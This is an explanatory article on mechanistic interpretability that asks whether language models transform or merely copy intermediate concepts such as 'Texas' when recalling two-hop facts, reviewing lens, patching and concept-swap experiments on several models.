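# Whether language models transform or copy intermediate concepts during factual recall

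## What happens inside a language model when it recalls a fact?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. In factual recall, the right prediction depends on knowledge that the text does not supply. For example, given "The capital of Texas is", a model continues with "Austin". The model stores what it learned about Texas in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, rather than in a database, and it uses those weights to produce the word in one pass through the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, study how this happens.

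Some facts take two steps to recall. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, and the model answered "Austin". A person would first recall that Dallas is in Texas, then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model never writes "Texas", so its answer doesn't show whether it worked out Austin from Texas, copied an Austin already stored with Dallas, or skipped Texas altogether. If models do reason through unwritten steps, auditors could try to read and check those steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, proposes this use for its own reading method. How a model recalls such facts also matters for correcting what it believes. Yang, Gribovskaya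 and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, point out that if a model recalls a compound fact whole, editing one of the underlying facts will not change the conclusion.

### One fact and two facts

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes single-fact recall in terms of a subject, a relation, and the attribute that the two together identify. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is Beats Music, the relation is ownership and the attribute is Apple. The prompt names the subject and the relation, but the attribute has to come from the model's weights.

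A two-hop question needs two such facts in sequence, with the attribute of the first serving as the subject of the second. Yang and colleagues treat each relation as a function, which makes the Dallas prompt a composition:

capital(state(Dallas)) = capital(Texas) = Austin

Texas is the intermediate concept here, the unstated entity that links the two facts. Some papers, including *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026), call it the bridge entity. A two-hop question also has a one-hop partner with the same answer, in this case "The capital of Texas is", which researchers can use to check separately whether a model knows the second fact.

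Language models can fail a two-hop question even when they get each single fact right. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews work on this "compositionality gap". In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) tried the Dallas pattern on Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model from Google, with 46 U.S. cities and with 51 cities around the world (for which the prompt asks about the country's capital). Gemma answered 25 of the U.S. prompts and 30 of the world prompts correctly. In most of its errors, it named the state or country instead of the capital, such as Florida for Tampa or Switzerland for Zurich. It seems to have completed the first hop but not the second, though a model that misread the question would make the same mistake.

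### The residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks. The Dallas prompt has about ten. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture, the transformer, in terms of its residual stream, the vector that the model keeps for each token and that every layer reads and adds to. Early layers can affect later ones through this stream, which does no processing itself.

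For each prompt, the residual stream forms a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Gemma-3-4B-it has 34 layers, and each cell holds a vector of 2,560 numbers, so the grid for the Dallas prompt has roughly 340 cells and about 870,000 numbers. A cell in the bottom row holds little more than the identity of its token. The model uses each cell in the top row to compute probabilities for the next token. The answer is the prediction from the top cell in the column for "is", where Gemma gives "Austin" a probability of 92 percent in the run that Zahedi and colleagues display.

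Information in this grid can travel only upwards and to the right, because each token's vector can draw on its own column and earlier columns but not on later ones. "State" comes before "Dallas", so nothing in its column can depend on Dallas. If the model derives Texas from Dallas, Texas can appear only in the "Dallas" and "is" columns. The "Dallas" column comes after "the capital of the state containing", so it has access to nearly the whole question. In principle, a model could compute Austin there, without using the last token's column.

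A model's depth also limits factual recall. Each layer runs once per token, in order, so a model that first represents Texas in layer 20 of 34 has only the later layers in which to retrieve the state's capital.

### Attention and MLP layers

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on each token's vector separately) updates the vector within one token. Both add their output to what was there before:

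h(next) = h + attention + MLP

Here h is one token's residual-stream vector as it enters the layer. In most models the MLP processes the vector after attention has added to it, but in some, such as GPT-J, which Geva and colleagues studied, attention and the MLP run in parallel.

Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. For a receiving token i, a head assigns a weight A(i,j) to each token j up to and including i, and then adds this to the vector of token i:

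W_O · Σ_j A(i,j) · W_V · h_j

The attention weights A determine which tokens the head draws on. The matrices W_V and W_O, which are fixed after training, determine what information the head takes from those tokens and how it encodes that information. If a head at "is" puts most of its weight on "Dallas", it adds part of the "Dallas" vector to the "is" vector. W_V and W_O can re-encode that part first, so "movement" is a fair but incomplete description of attention.

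An MLP layer multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to the result and multiplies by a second matrix. One common reading, which Geva and colleagues cite, treats the layer as a memory with keys and values. In this reading, the first matrix detects patterns in the vector, and the second matrix writes an output associated with each pattern that matches. For example, a layer might match a vector that contains both Texas and the request for a capital, and write Austin.

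*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". In the first layer, an attention head copies "Nobel" into the vector for "Peace" without transforming it. In the second layer, a single MLP neuron responds to the combination of "Nobel" and "Peace" by raising the score of "Prize", a word that was not in the input.

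In a real model, the two kinds of step interleave across dozens of layers. Throughout, attention is the only part that carries information from one token to another, as Geva and colleagues stress, so any information about Dallas in the "is" vector must have come through an attention head.

The additive update also makes the grid harder to interpret. Information that a layer writes into the stream stays there until another layer deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues observe. Texas may therefore remain visible at "Dallas" long after the last component that uses it has run, or even if no component ever uses it.

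### Recall from the weights and copying from the prompt

A model can also predict a word correctly by copying it from earlier in the prompt. Some attention heads do this by attending to the earlier word and passing it on as the prediction. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested copying against recall in the 12-layer model GPT-2 small. They chose 10,000 facts that the model completes correctly on its own, such as "iPhone was developed by Apple", and put a false version before each, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model then gave the false word a higher probability than the true one in 96 percent of cases.

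Ortu and colleagues also found that the two words were represented at different positions in the early layers. The true attribute (Apple) appeared most strongly at the subject, "iPhone", where the weights had supplied it, and the false one (Google) at the position where the prompt had stated it. In the later layers, both signals were strongest at the last token, where the model makes its prediction.

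Neither "Texas" nor "Austin" occurs in the Dallas prompt, so copying from the text cannot explain the answer. But once the weights have supplied Texas or Austin in the "Dallas" column, an attention head may copy either one to the "is" column. The dispute over intermediate concepts is about this internal copying.

### Concepts as directions

Nobody can recognise the concept of Texas by looking at a vector's 2,560 numbers. Examining individual neurons helps little, because the same neuron typically takes part in several unrelated functions. Researchers have had more success with directions in the space of vectors. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes the working assumption that information about a concept behaves approximately like a direction, so adding the right vector strengthens the concept and subtracting it weakens the concept. A feature is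 a learned direction that tends to respond to one recognisable concept, which may be as narrow as a particular word or as broad as a sentiment or a plan. Lindsey and colleagues, whose work depends on features, concede that the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

The dot product measures how much of a concept a vector holds. To compute it, multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Suppose a toy model used vectors of only two numbers, and suppose its direction for Texas were d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. For the vector h = (2, 1),

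h · d = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0

so h holds two units of Texas. The vector (−0.8, 0.6) is perpendicular to d, and its dot product with d is zero. Subtracting 2.0 × d from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), a vector with no Texas in it and everything else intact. Researchers use the same arithmetic, in thousands of dimensions, to take one concept out of a vector and put another in.

Real vectors have too few dimensions to give every concept its own. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so even its word directions cannot all be perpendicular to one another. A vector with a large Oklahoma component may have a positive dot product with the Texas direction merely because the two directions overlap. A positive dot product is therefore weak evidence on its own, and it helps to compare it with the dot product for a state unrelated to the question.

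### The logit lens

A model already contains one set of directions that come with labels. Its last step multiplies the top vector by the unembedding matrix W_U, which holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary, and so takes a dot product with every word at once. The resulting scores are called logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities. The logit lens applies this last step to a vector h from any layer:

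logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

where norm is the rescaling that the model applies to its final vector anyway. The result is the prediction that the model would make if every remaining layer added nothing.

*J-Space* shows the method on another two-hop question, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", in a 34-layer version of Gemma. At the last token, the lower layers shown yield bland continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" follows at layer 29. Zahedi and colleagues applied the lens to the Dallas pattern, using the 25 U.S. prompts that Gemma answered correctly. At the city's own token, the state did not enter the top five words until layer 22 (the median over prompts). At the last token, it entered at layer 25, before the capital did.

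If the model takes two steps, we would expect the intermediate concept to appear before the answer. But the lens can miss it. Layers change how a vector encodes facts as well as adding new ones, so an early vector read through the final output layer can come out as gibberish even when the concept is there. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which reads a vector by its average linear effect on the words the model outputs now or later, often finds the concept many layers sooner. A clear reading can also mislead, because a word can be readable in a cell that contributes nothing to the answer.

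### Activation patching

Researchers test whether a cell matters by changing it. Activation patching replaces an internal vector with its value from a run on another prompt and measures the change in output. For example, one could run the model on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", save the vector at "Oakland" after layer 15, then run the Dallas prompt and paste the saved vector over the one at "Dallas" after the same layer. The later layers then compute as usual. If the answer shifts from Austin to Sacramento, some difference between the two vectors affects the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda emphasise that a patch can trace only such differences. Both prompts ask for the capital of a state, so this pair can't show where the model represents that request. The patch also changes several concepts at once, because the pasted vector brings in both Oakland and California, and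 Sacramento too if the model has already found it by that layer.

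## What would count as transforming, and what as copying?

Any account of the Dallas question has to end with Austin at the last token. The accounts differ over which earlier representations that answer depends on, so it helps to draw each as a causal diagram. An arrow from one concept to another means that changing the first alone would change the second.

| Account | Causal diagram |
|---|---|
| Transformation | Dallas → Texas → Austin |
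| Carried answer | Dallas → a vector with both Texas and Austin in it; only the Austin part → the output |
| Shortcut | Dallas → Austin, with no arrow leaving Texas |

Under the transformation account, a later component takes Texas as input and produces Austin, which was not in the representation before. Under the carried-answer account, the vector that holds Texas already holds Austin, and later components only select Austin and move it to the last token. Under the shortcut account, Dallas leads directly to Austin, perhaps because the two names often appeared together in the training text. The model may still represent Texas, but it does not use it to produce the answer.

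The carried-answer account covers only what happens after a given layer. Suppose layer 8 derives Austin from Texas in the "Dallas" column and the layers above just carry it. An experiment on layer 15 would show a carried answer, even though the model took both steps. The result would be the same if layer 8 had instead taken a shortcut and retrieved Austin straight from Dallas. So anyone who claims that a model transforms Texas into Austin has to specify which layers they mean.

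Because each layer runs only once, transformation also requires the layers that link Dallas to Texas to come before those that link Texas to Austin. A shortcut needs only one lookup, which can happen in any layer. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) reason that if models spread facts evenly over their layers, the facts would be in the right order for transformation about half the time. They tried to force this order in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, by training layers 0 to 12 on invented facts like "Russ is married to Hay" and layers 12 to 24 on ones like "Hay was born in Showing". The model still couldn't directly give the birthplace of Russ's spouse, so the right order doesn't seem to be enough.

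Researchers can also use invented facts to rule out a memorised shortcut. Balesni and colleagues found that models could often combine one invented fact with one they already knew. For example, after learning that a fictional Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could say who created Kevin's favourite language. No training text linked Kevin to Python's creator, so the model must have combined the two facts. This doesn't show at which layer the model combined them, or whether it also combines facts for Dallas, where a direct association is available.

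### A copied Texas fits all three accounts

Suppose a lens shows Texas at "is" as well as at "Dallas" because an attention head has copied it there. This doesn't favour any of the three accounts, since the copy could appear under each of them. Under the transformation account, a layer at "is" could turn the copy into Austin, but a layer at "Dallas" could also have done that already, leaving the copy unused. Under the carried-answer account, a head that moves the mixed vector brings Texas along with Austin. Under the shortcut account, a head that attends to "Dallas" may still copy Texas along with the other information there.

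Information seems to reach the last token whether or not the answer depends on it. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) took arithmetic word problems and made ten versions of each that differed only in one digit. It subtracted the average of the ten last-token vectors from each version's vector, then trained a classifier to identify the digit. On types of question it had not seen, the classifier was right 92 to 97 percent of the time in Ouro-1.4B (a model that runs its layers up to four times), against 10 percent by chance. The same method recovered a colour word from a sentence irrelevant to the answer at least 99 percent of the time.

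These traces were faint. An ordinary classifier, given one version of a question at a time, identified the digit in only 15 to 23 percent of cases. A lens that ranks Texas first among all words is detecting a much stronger signal. But the model may not use a strong signal either, and only an intervention can show whether it does.

### Several routes at once

More than one account may also be true of the same model. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found two groups of attention heads that copy text from the prompt in parallel. One group copies single tokens, and the other copies whole words or names as concepts. In the open model Llama-2-7b, they disabled each group in turn by replacing its outputs with average values. Without the token heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. Without the concept heads, it got worse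 at translating but could still copy nonsense. With either group disabled, it could still copy ordinary English words, because the other group could do it. So a route may have contributed to an answer even if the model still gives that answer when the route is removed.

Something similar could be true of Dallas. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their contributions to a word's score roughly add up too. Suppose the route through Texas raises Austin's score by 3 and a direct route from Dallas raises it by 2. If an experimenter replaces Texas with California in the model and leaves the direct route alone, Sacramento gets 3, Austin keeps 2, and the model answers Sacramento. If the two numbers were reversed, the model would still answer Austin, even though the route through Texas had supplied two fifths of Austin's score. An experiment that records only the top answer would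 suggest pure transformation in the first case and none in the second.

### What attention does to what it moves

If attention only copied and MLPs only transformed, we could tell the accounts apart by finding out which kind of layer produces Austin at the last token. That division of labour is only a first approximation, because what a head does to the information it moves depends on the product of its two fixed matrices, W_OV = W_O · W_V. For a concept with direction d, the head copies the concept if

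W_OV · d ≈ λd, with λ greater than zero

which means that the concept comes out pointing the same way as it went in, only longer or shorter. With T for the Texas direction and A for the Austin direction, a head for which W_OV · T ≈ λT copies Texas. A head for which W_OV · T ≈ λA receives Texas and writes Austin.

A head can also re-encode a concept, by writing Texas in a new direction that later layers still treat as Texas. This is best counted as copying, since the concept is the same. The concept heads that Feucht and colleagues studied work like this. They pass on a word's meaning in a language-independent form, which the model can then express in another language.

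Some attention heads change the concept itself. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) describe heads that receive "Monday" and promote "Tuesday", or receive "January" and promote "February". They count a head as a successor head if it promotes the next item above all others in the same list for more than half of the items in their lists of numbers, days, months and letters. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The first MLP layer processes each word before the head receives it, so attention isn't solely responsible for the change. But when they isolated a feature shared by numbers with the same last digit and multiplied it by the head's matrix alone, the result favoured numbers ending in the next digit.

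The case closest to Texas and Austin comes from Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. They multiplied each head's matrix by the model's word vectors on both sides to get a table of scores for how strongly the head promotes each output word given each input word. A copying head has its high scores on the diagonal, where each word is paired with itself, while a country-to-capital head has them at pairs such as France and Paris. To test whether the country-to-capital heads matter, they switched off up to 150 of the highest-scoring ones in Pythia 12B, an open research model. Accuracy on prompts such as "The capital of France is" fell from 97 percent to zero, but removing the same number of random heads left it at 95 percent. Accuracy hardly changed on control tasks that used other relations. In this model at least, naming capitals depends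 on attention heads whose weights link countries directly to their capitals.

An MLP can strengthen a concept without changing it. So we can't tell from the type of component that writes Austin whether the model transformed Texas into Austin or copied Austin. We need to know whether that component's input was Texas or Austin.

### A toy example with four directions

Let T, C, A and S be the directions for Texas, California, Austin and Sacramento. Each has length one and is perpendicular to the others. For simplicity, this example considers only the vector for the city and what one later layer writes when it reads that vector.

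Let T, C, A and S be the directions for Texas, California, Austin and Sacramento. Under the transformation account, the vector for Dallas is T and the vector for Oakland is C, and the later layer maps T to A and C to S. Under the carried-answer account, the two vectors are T + 0.6A and C + 0.6S, and the later layer passes on only the components along A and S.

An experimenter edits the Dallas vector in one of two ways. A concept swap replaces the T component with the same amount of C. Activation patching replaces the whole vector with the Oakland vector. The table shows the vector after each edit, then an arrow and what the later layer writes.

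| Edit | Transformation | Carried answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | T → A (Austin) | T + 0.6A → 0.6A (Austin) |
| Swap T for C | C → S (Sacramento) | C + 0.6A → 0.6A (Austin) |
| Paste the Oakland vector | C → S (Sacramento) | C + 0.6S → 0.6S (Sacramento) |

Pasting the vector produces Sacramento under both accounts, because any stored capital comes with it. Only the swap separates them. But the swap can't separate a carried answer from the shortcut, in which the later layer uses Dallas directly instead of Texas. In both cases, the swap leaves Austin in place and the paste gives Sacramento.

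### Contaminated directions

The swap works as a test only if the experimenter has the pure directions T and C. In practice, researchers have to estimate them from the model. One way is to average the model's vectors over many prompts about Texas and subtract the average over prompts about other states. If the carried-answer account is true, each of those Texas vectors holds some Austin, so the averaging yields something like T + 0.6A under the label "Texas", and C + 0.6S under the label "California". Subtracting one from the Dallas vector and adding the other gives

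(T + 0.6A) − (T + 0.6A) + (C + 0.6S) = C + 0.6S

which is exactly the Oakland vector. The later layer reads 0.6S and the model answers Sacramento. The experimenter meant to change only the state but has pasted in the new answer with it. The carried-answer account now gives the same result as the transformation account.

Much less contamination can be enough. Suppose the estimated directions are T + eA and C + eS, where e is the degree of contamination. If the swap adds as much of the new direction as it removes of the old, Sacramento overtakes Austin in the toy carried-answer model once e exceeds about 0.28. Many experiments use a stronger swap. For the Dallas question, Zahedi and colleagues add four times as much of the new direction as they remove of the old, which would lower the toy model's threshold to about 0.11. At that strength, when e is 0.12, the edited vector holds 0.47 of Austin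 and 0.51 of Sacramento.

A swap's success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how much of the answer the directions contain, though this doesn't mean that published swaps succeed because of contamination. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* raises this concern about its own example, a question about how many legs a spider has. The "spider" direction might include some "8", and the "ant" direction some "6". The paper tests for this by comparing the layers at which swaps of the concept and swaps of the answer take effect.

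Another remedy is to remove the unwanted part from the directions before the swap. Shalev Merin did this for two-step sums in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The model had to work out an intermediate value b from two digits in the question, write it down, and then use it to get the answer. Replacing the values along the directions for b with those from another problem changed the b that the model wrote in 30 percent of cases. But those directions overlapped with the ones for a digit copied from the question. With the overlap removed, the same edit worked in only 2 percent of cases, so nearly all of the apparent effect had depended on the overlap. The contamination here came from an input rather than from the answer, but the same reasoning applies.

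Removing the overlap can also remove part of the concept. In these experiments, 75 to 85 percent of the original directions remained, so the edit still acted on most of b. When Shalev Merin had the model answer without writing b and also removed the answer's directions, only 35 to 54 percent remained. A failed swap is then weak evidence, because the experimenter may have removed the intermediate value along with the overlap.

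### When the vector holds many answers

The carried-answer account also has a version that is harder to test. Instead of one answer, the vector might hold a bundle of facts about Texas: its capital, its largest city, its governor and so on. With H for Houston and G for the governor, the Dallas vector would be

T + 0.6A + 0.6H + 0.6G

and the question would determine which part the later layers pass on. "The capital of the state containing Dallas" selects A, and "the largest city in the state containing Dallas" selects H. The later layers would respond flexibly to the question without ever using T. Measurements of how much models add to an entity's vector before anything reads it make this more than an idle possibility.

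A bundle makes contamination harder to avoid. *Verbalizable Representations* also estimates a direction for an intermediate concept by averaging over prompts that hint at the concept in different ways and ask different questions about it. Varying the questions helps cancel out an answer that appears only when a prompt asks for it. But if the model adds the whole bundle whenever it represents Texas, the bundle will be present for every prompt and will remain in the average.

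*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that replacing the direction for France with the one for China, in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, changed all three answers to fit China. Over 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the expected answer in 76, or in 101 at double strength. We would expect this result if several later components all take the country as their input, but also if the "China" direction is a bundle containing Beijing, Chinese and Asia, and each question picks out one of them.

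The bundle explanation becomes less plausible as the questions become more unusual, since a model can't store an answer to every possible question. For instance, a prompt could name the city, then give each state a made-up code word and ask for the code word of the city's state. The city's vector can't contain information from later in the text, so the model would have to use the state itself. A correct answer would show that the model can use Texas as an input, though it might still select from a bundle when asked for the capital. In the original prompt, the question comes before "Dallas", so the city's vector could hold just the capital rather than a bundle.

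### When selecting differs from computing

A workable way to distinguish copying from transforming is by where the model stores the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. If earlier layers store it, later layers copy the answer and can use one general rule to read out the capital of every state, whereas later layers that transform need a separate association for each state. A vector that identifies Dallas doesn't count as already containing Austin just because someone could look up the capital, since that would make the distinction meaningless.

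One could look for such a rule by fitting a single linear map from city vectors to capitals on 40 states and testing it on the other ten. If the map gives the right capitals for those ten, the vectors encode capitals in a common format, since a table of 40 associations would not help with new states. That would not show that the model uses this information, so the experimenter would also have to remove the capitals from the vectors and see whether the model's answer changes.

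By this criterion, even the country-to-capital heads are hard to classify. They may be computing the capital when they turn the word vector for France into the one for Paris. But the vector for France may already contain some information about Paris, because the two words occur together so often in the training data. The heads might then be reading out the capital with a general rule. Elhelo and Geva show that the model needs these heads, but their method doesn't distinguish between the two possibilities.

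Sometimes transforming and copying can't be distinguished. Shalev Merin gave Ouro-1.4B problems of the form a + b − c and found a weak trace of a + b just before the last digit of the answer. The model might have formed a + b on the way to the answer, or it might have formed the answer some other way and then added c back, which also gives a + b. No choice of classifier labels can separate these two possibilities, because both give the same digit for every problem. The same difficulty could arise with Texas. The toy example assumed a direction T that is separate from the model's representations of the state's attributes. If the model represents Texas only as the sum of its capital, its cities, its governor and its other attributes, there is no separate T to swap, and selecting Austin from Texas is the same operation as computing it from Texas.

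## When a model recalls a single fact, is the answer computed or moved?

A two-hop question combines two single facts, and researchers have studied single-fact recall for longer and in more detail. Their results bear directly on the carried-answer account, because if models add a set of facts to an entity's vector before those facts are needed, this should be detectable even with prompts as simple as "The capital of Texas is".

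By 2023, several groups had described roughly the same mechanism. Early MLP layers add attributes of Texas to the vector at the "Texas" token. Attention brings the relation, "capital of", to the last token, where attention heads use it to extract the requested attribute, Austin, from the "Texas" vector. In this account, the model looks up Austin at the "Texas" token and then moves it to the last token, but most of the supporting experiments don't rule out Austin first appearing later.

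### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a kind of activation patching that damages the entity's name and then repairs one vector at a time. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each of 1,000 prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal, and they saved every vector from it. In the second, they added random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer, Seattle. The third run had the same noise, but they restored a single vector, at one token and one layer, to its saved value. With P for the probability of the correct answer, they measured

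total effect = P(normal) − P(noise)

indirect effect = P(noise, one vector restored) − P(noise)

The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the vector at the last token of the name, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

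Meng and colleagues then restored a vector at the name while holding the MLP outputs above it at their noisy values. Vectors from the lowest layers no longer helped, but vectors from higher layers worked almost as well as before. Apparently, the middle MLP layers have to process the vector for "Space Needle" before it is useful, and vectors from higher layers have already been through them.

From this, Meng and colleagues hypothesised that the middle MLP layers recall properties of the entity and that attention in the upper layers copies the result to the last token. On this account, the model would have the answer by about the middle of the network and only move it after that. But restoring a vector, like any patch, brings back everything in it at once, so the result would look the same if the vector held only the identity of the Space Needle and a later attention head looked up Seattle.

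They also edited facts by making a small calculated change to the weights of one MLP layer. On 10,000 test facts, GPT-2 XL gave the target answer 99.8 percent of the time after the edit, up from 22.2 percent before. So changing one layer's output at the entity's token can be enough to change the answer. This doesn't show that the original fact was stored in that layer. Geva and colleagues cite later work in which edits succeeded in layers other than the ones where such methods had located the fact.

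### Enrichment and extraction

Geva and colleagues investigated what information the entity's vector contains and what attention extracts from it. They used the same size of GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, with about 1,200 facts for each that the model recalled correctly. First, they stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a band of neighbouring layers. Blocking the entity's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45 percent, and the layers where this mattered most came earlier. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the entity does.

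They then applied the logit lens to the last token of the entity's name. For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring words at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". For each entity, they measured the share of the top 50 words, leaving out common words, that also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. This share rose through the layers to almost 50 percent, compared with 4 percent in GPT-2 for the average of the name's input vectors. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at that token reduced the share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30 percent.

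Geva and colleagues call this process enrichment. It is the best evidence that models gather many facts about an entity, since most of the words are unrelated to the question in the prompt. But the measure is too coarse to show how the model added any one word. A passage about Dallas could easily mention Austin, so Austin would count as an attribute of Dallas. Early layers might add Austin to the "Dallas" vector along with the city's football team, without using Texas.

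To study the extraction step, Geva and colleagues used the logit lens on what each attention layer wrote to the last token. In 68.2 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer wrote a vector whose top word was the model's final answer. MLP layers did so in 31.3 percent. When the researchers blocked attention to the entity, the figure for attention layers fell to 30.2 percent.

They also checked whether attention just copies the answer from the entity's token. If it did, the answer should already be the top word there, but its average rank was 999.5 in a vocabulary of about 50,000. This counts against the simplest form of copying, in which the "Texas" vector already holds "Austin" in the form that the output layer reads. The vector could still hold the answer in another encoding, which the attention head translates. The average rank can also mislead, because a few answers ranked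 in the tens of thousands would produce it even if most were near the top.

Some attention heads appear to supply part of the fact. For 30.2 percent of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights rank the answer among the ten strongest outputs for a token of the entity's name. If the association is in the head's weights, the head is at least partly computing the answer. But extraction still depends on enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers an early version of the entity's vector, the extraction rate fell by as much as half.

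### The sports of 1,500 athletes

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest case of a model moving an answer. It examines how the open model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. The study used 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50 percent. Each prompt stated that Tiger Woods plays golf and then asked about one of the athletes.

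A first name or a surname alone seldom identifies an athlete, so the model has to combine them. Attention in the first two layers combines the parts of the name at the name's last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the result into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport. In layer 16, attention head L16H20 moves the sport to the last token of the prompt, and several heads in later layers amplify the signal.

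To test the last step, the Google DeepMind team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with one linear operation built from the weights of attention head L16H20 and the output directions for the three sports. This operation gave the right sport for 98 percent of athletes when applied to the vector at the athlete's name. It was still right for about 90 percent when applied to the vector at layer 6, ten layers before the head runs. When the team gave the model only the athletes' names, with no mention of sport, they could read the sport from the vectors almost as easily.

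Pythia therefore looks up an athlete's sport when it processes the name, whether or not the prompt requires it, and later moves the result. The experimenters took the operation from the model's own weights rather than training it on the athletes, so they can't have taught it the answers. But three sports are an easy case, because a head needs only three output directions to serve all 1,500 athletes, while a head that names state capitals needs fifty. The team conjectured that models recall other kinds of fact in a similar way but didn't test this.

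### One linear map for a whole relation

Another group studied everything between the entity's vector and the answer as a single function. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for many relations this function is close to linear. Let s be the vector at the entity's last token in some middle layer, and let F(s) be the final vector at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the answer. Their approximation is

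F(s) ≈ βWs + b

The matrix W describes how much each number in the final vector changes when each number in s changes slightly, averaged over eight example facts. The vector b is the average of F(s) − Ws. The number β, which is greater than one, corrects for W's tendency to underestimate the size of the change.

For the relation "plays the instrument", one such map should take Miles Davis to the trumpet and Cat Stevens to the guitar. Hernandez and colleagues tried 47 relations on GPT-J and tested each map on entities outside its eight examples. In 48 percent of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the full model for most entities. In others, such as a company and its CEO, the map failed even though GPT-J answered correctly.

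The maps did much worse on the name's input vector, before enrichment, so they depend on what the early layers add. Applying the output layer directly to s also worked less well than applying the map first. Like the low ranks that Geva and colleagues found, this suggests that if the answer is in the entity's vector, the later layers have to convert it before the output layer can use it.

That conversion is a computation of some kind, but it needn't be the retrieval of a fact. Take the toy carried-answer vectors from the previous section, T + 0.6A for Texas and C + 0.6S for California. Two different linear maps can turn them into capitals:

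W₁ = A·Aᵀ + S·Sᵀ

W₂ = A·Tᵀ + S·Cᵀ

W₁ reads out a stored answer by keeping whatever part of the vector is a capital, which gives 0.6A for Texas. W₂ computes a new answer by looking up each state in a table, which gives A. Both yield Austin. Hernandez and colleagues derived W from the model's own layers, so W would include such a table if the layers had one, and would then work for new entities too.

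The test on held-out states from the previous section avoids this problem because it fits a map only to inputs and outputs. Hernandez and colleagues tried such a fit, using linear regression on the same eight examples, and it was less accurate. But eight examples are far too few to determine a map between vectors with thousands of entries. The relations with no good linear map may be better evidence for a late computation, provided the failures don't come from how W was estimated.

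### "Capital of" as an addition

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found evidence that looks more like transformation. They gave GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, a question about the capital of Poland after an example about France. At the last token, the logit lens's top word was "Poland" at layer 18 and "Warsaw" after the layer 19 MLP had added its output. The country also appeared before the capital in larger models, with up to 176 billion parameters. This order suggests that attention moves the country to the last token and that an MLP there turns it into the answer.

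Merullo and colleagues then tested what the MLP had added. They saved its output vector, o, from the Poland prompt and inserted it in place of the outputs of several late MLP layers while the model read nonsense such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The pattern leads the model to predict "China" and gives no hint that anyone wants a capital. With the inserted vector, "Beijing" rose to the top. In symbols,

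x(Poland) + o ≈ x(Warsaw)

x(China) + o ≈ x(Beijing)

where x(Poland) is the vector at the last token when it represents Poland. Across countries, the average rank of the right capital improved from about 10th to 3rd, and it became the top word in 21.3 percent of cases. In about 37 percent of cases, the vector had no real effect. With U.S. states, the capital rose from about 17th to 4th.

The result is odd if the MLP is where the model stores the capital of Poland. The vector o came from a prompt about Poland and has no information about China, so whatever makes the answer Beijing and not Warsaw has to come from the vector for China, from other layers, or from how the output layer arranges its words. Judged by where the model stores the association, adding o is closer to a general rule for reading out capitals than to a lookup. The logit lens clearly shows the step from "Poland" to "Warsaw",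 but that does not establish that the MLP retrieved the fact.

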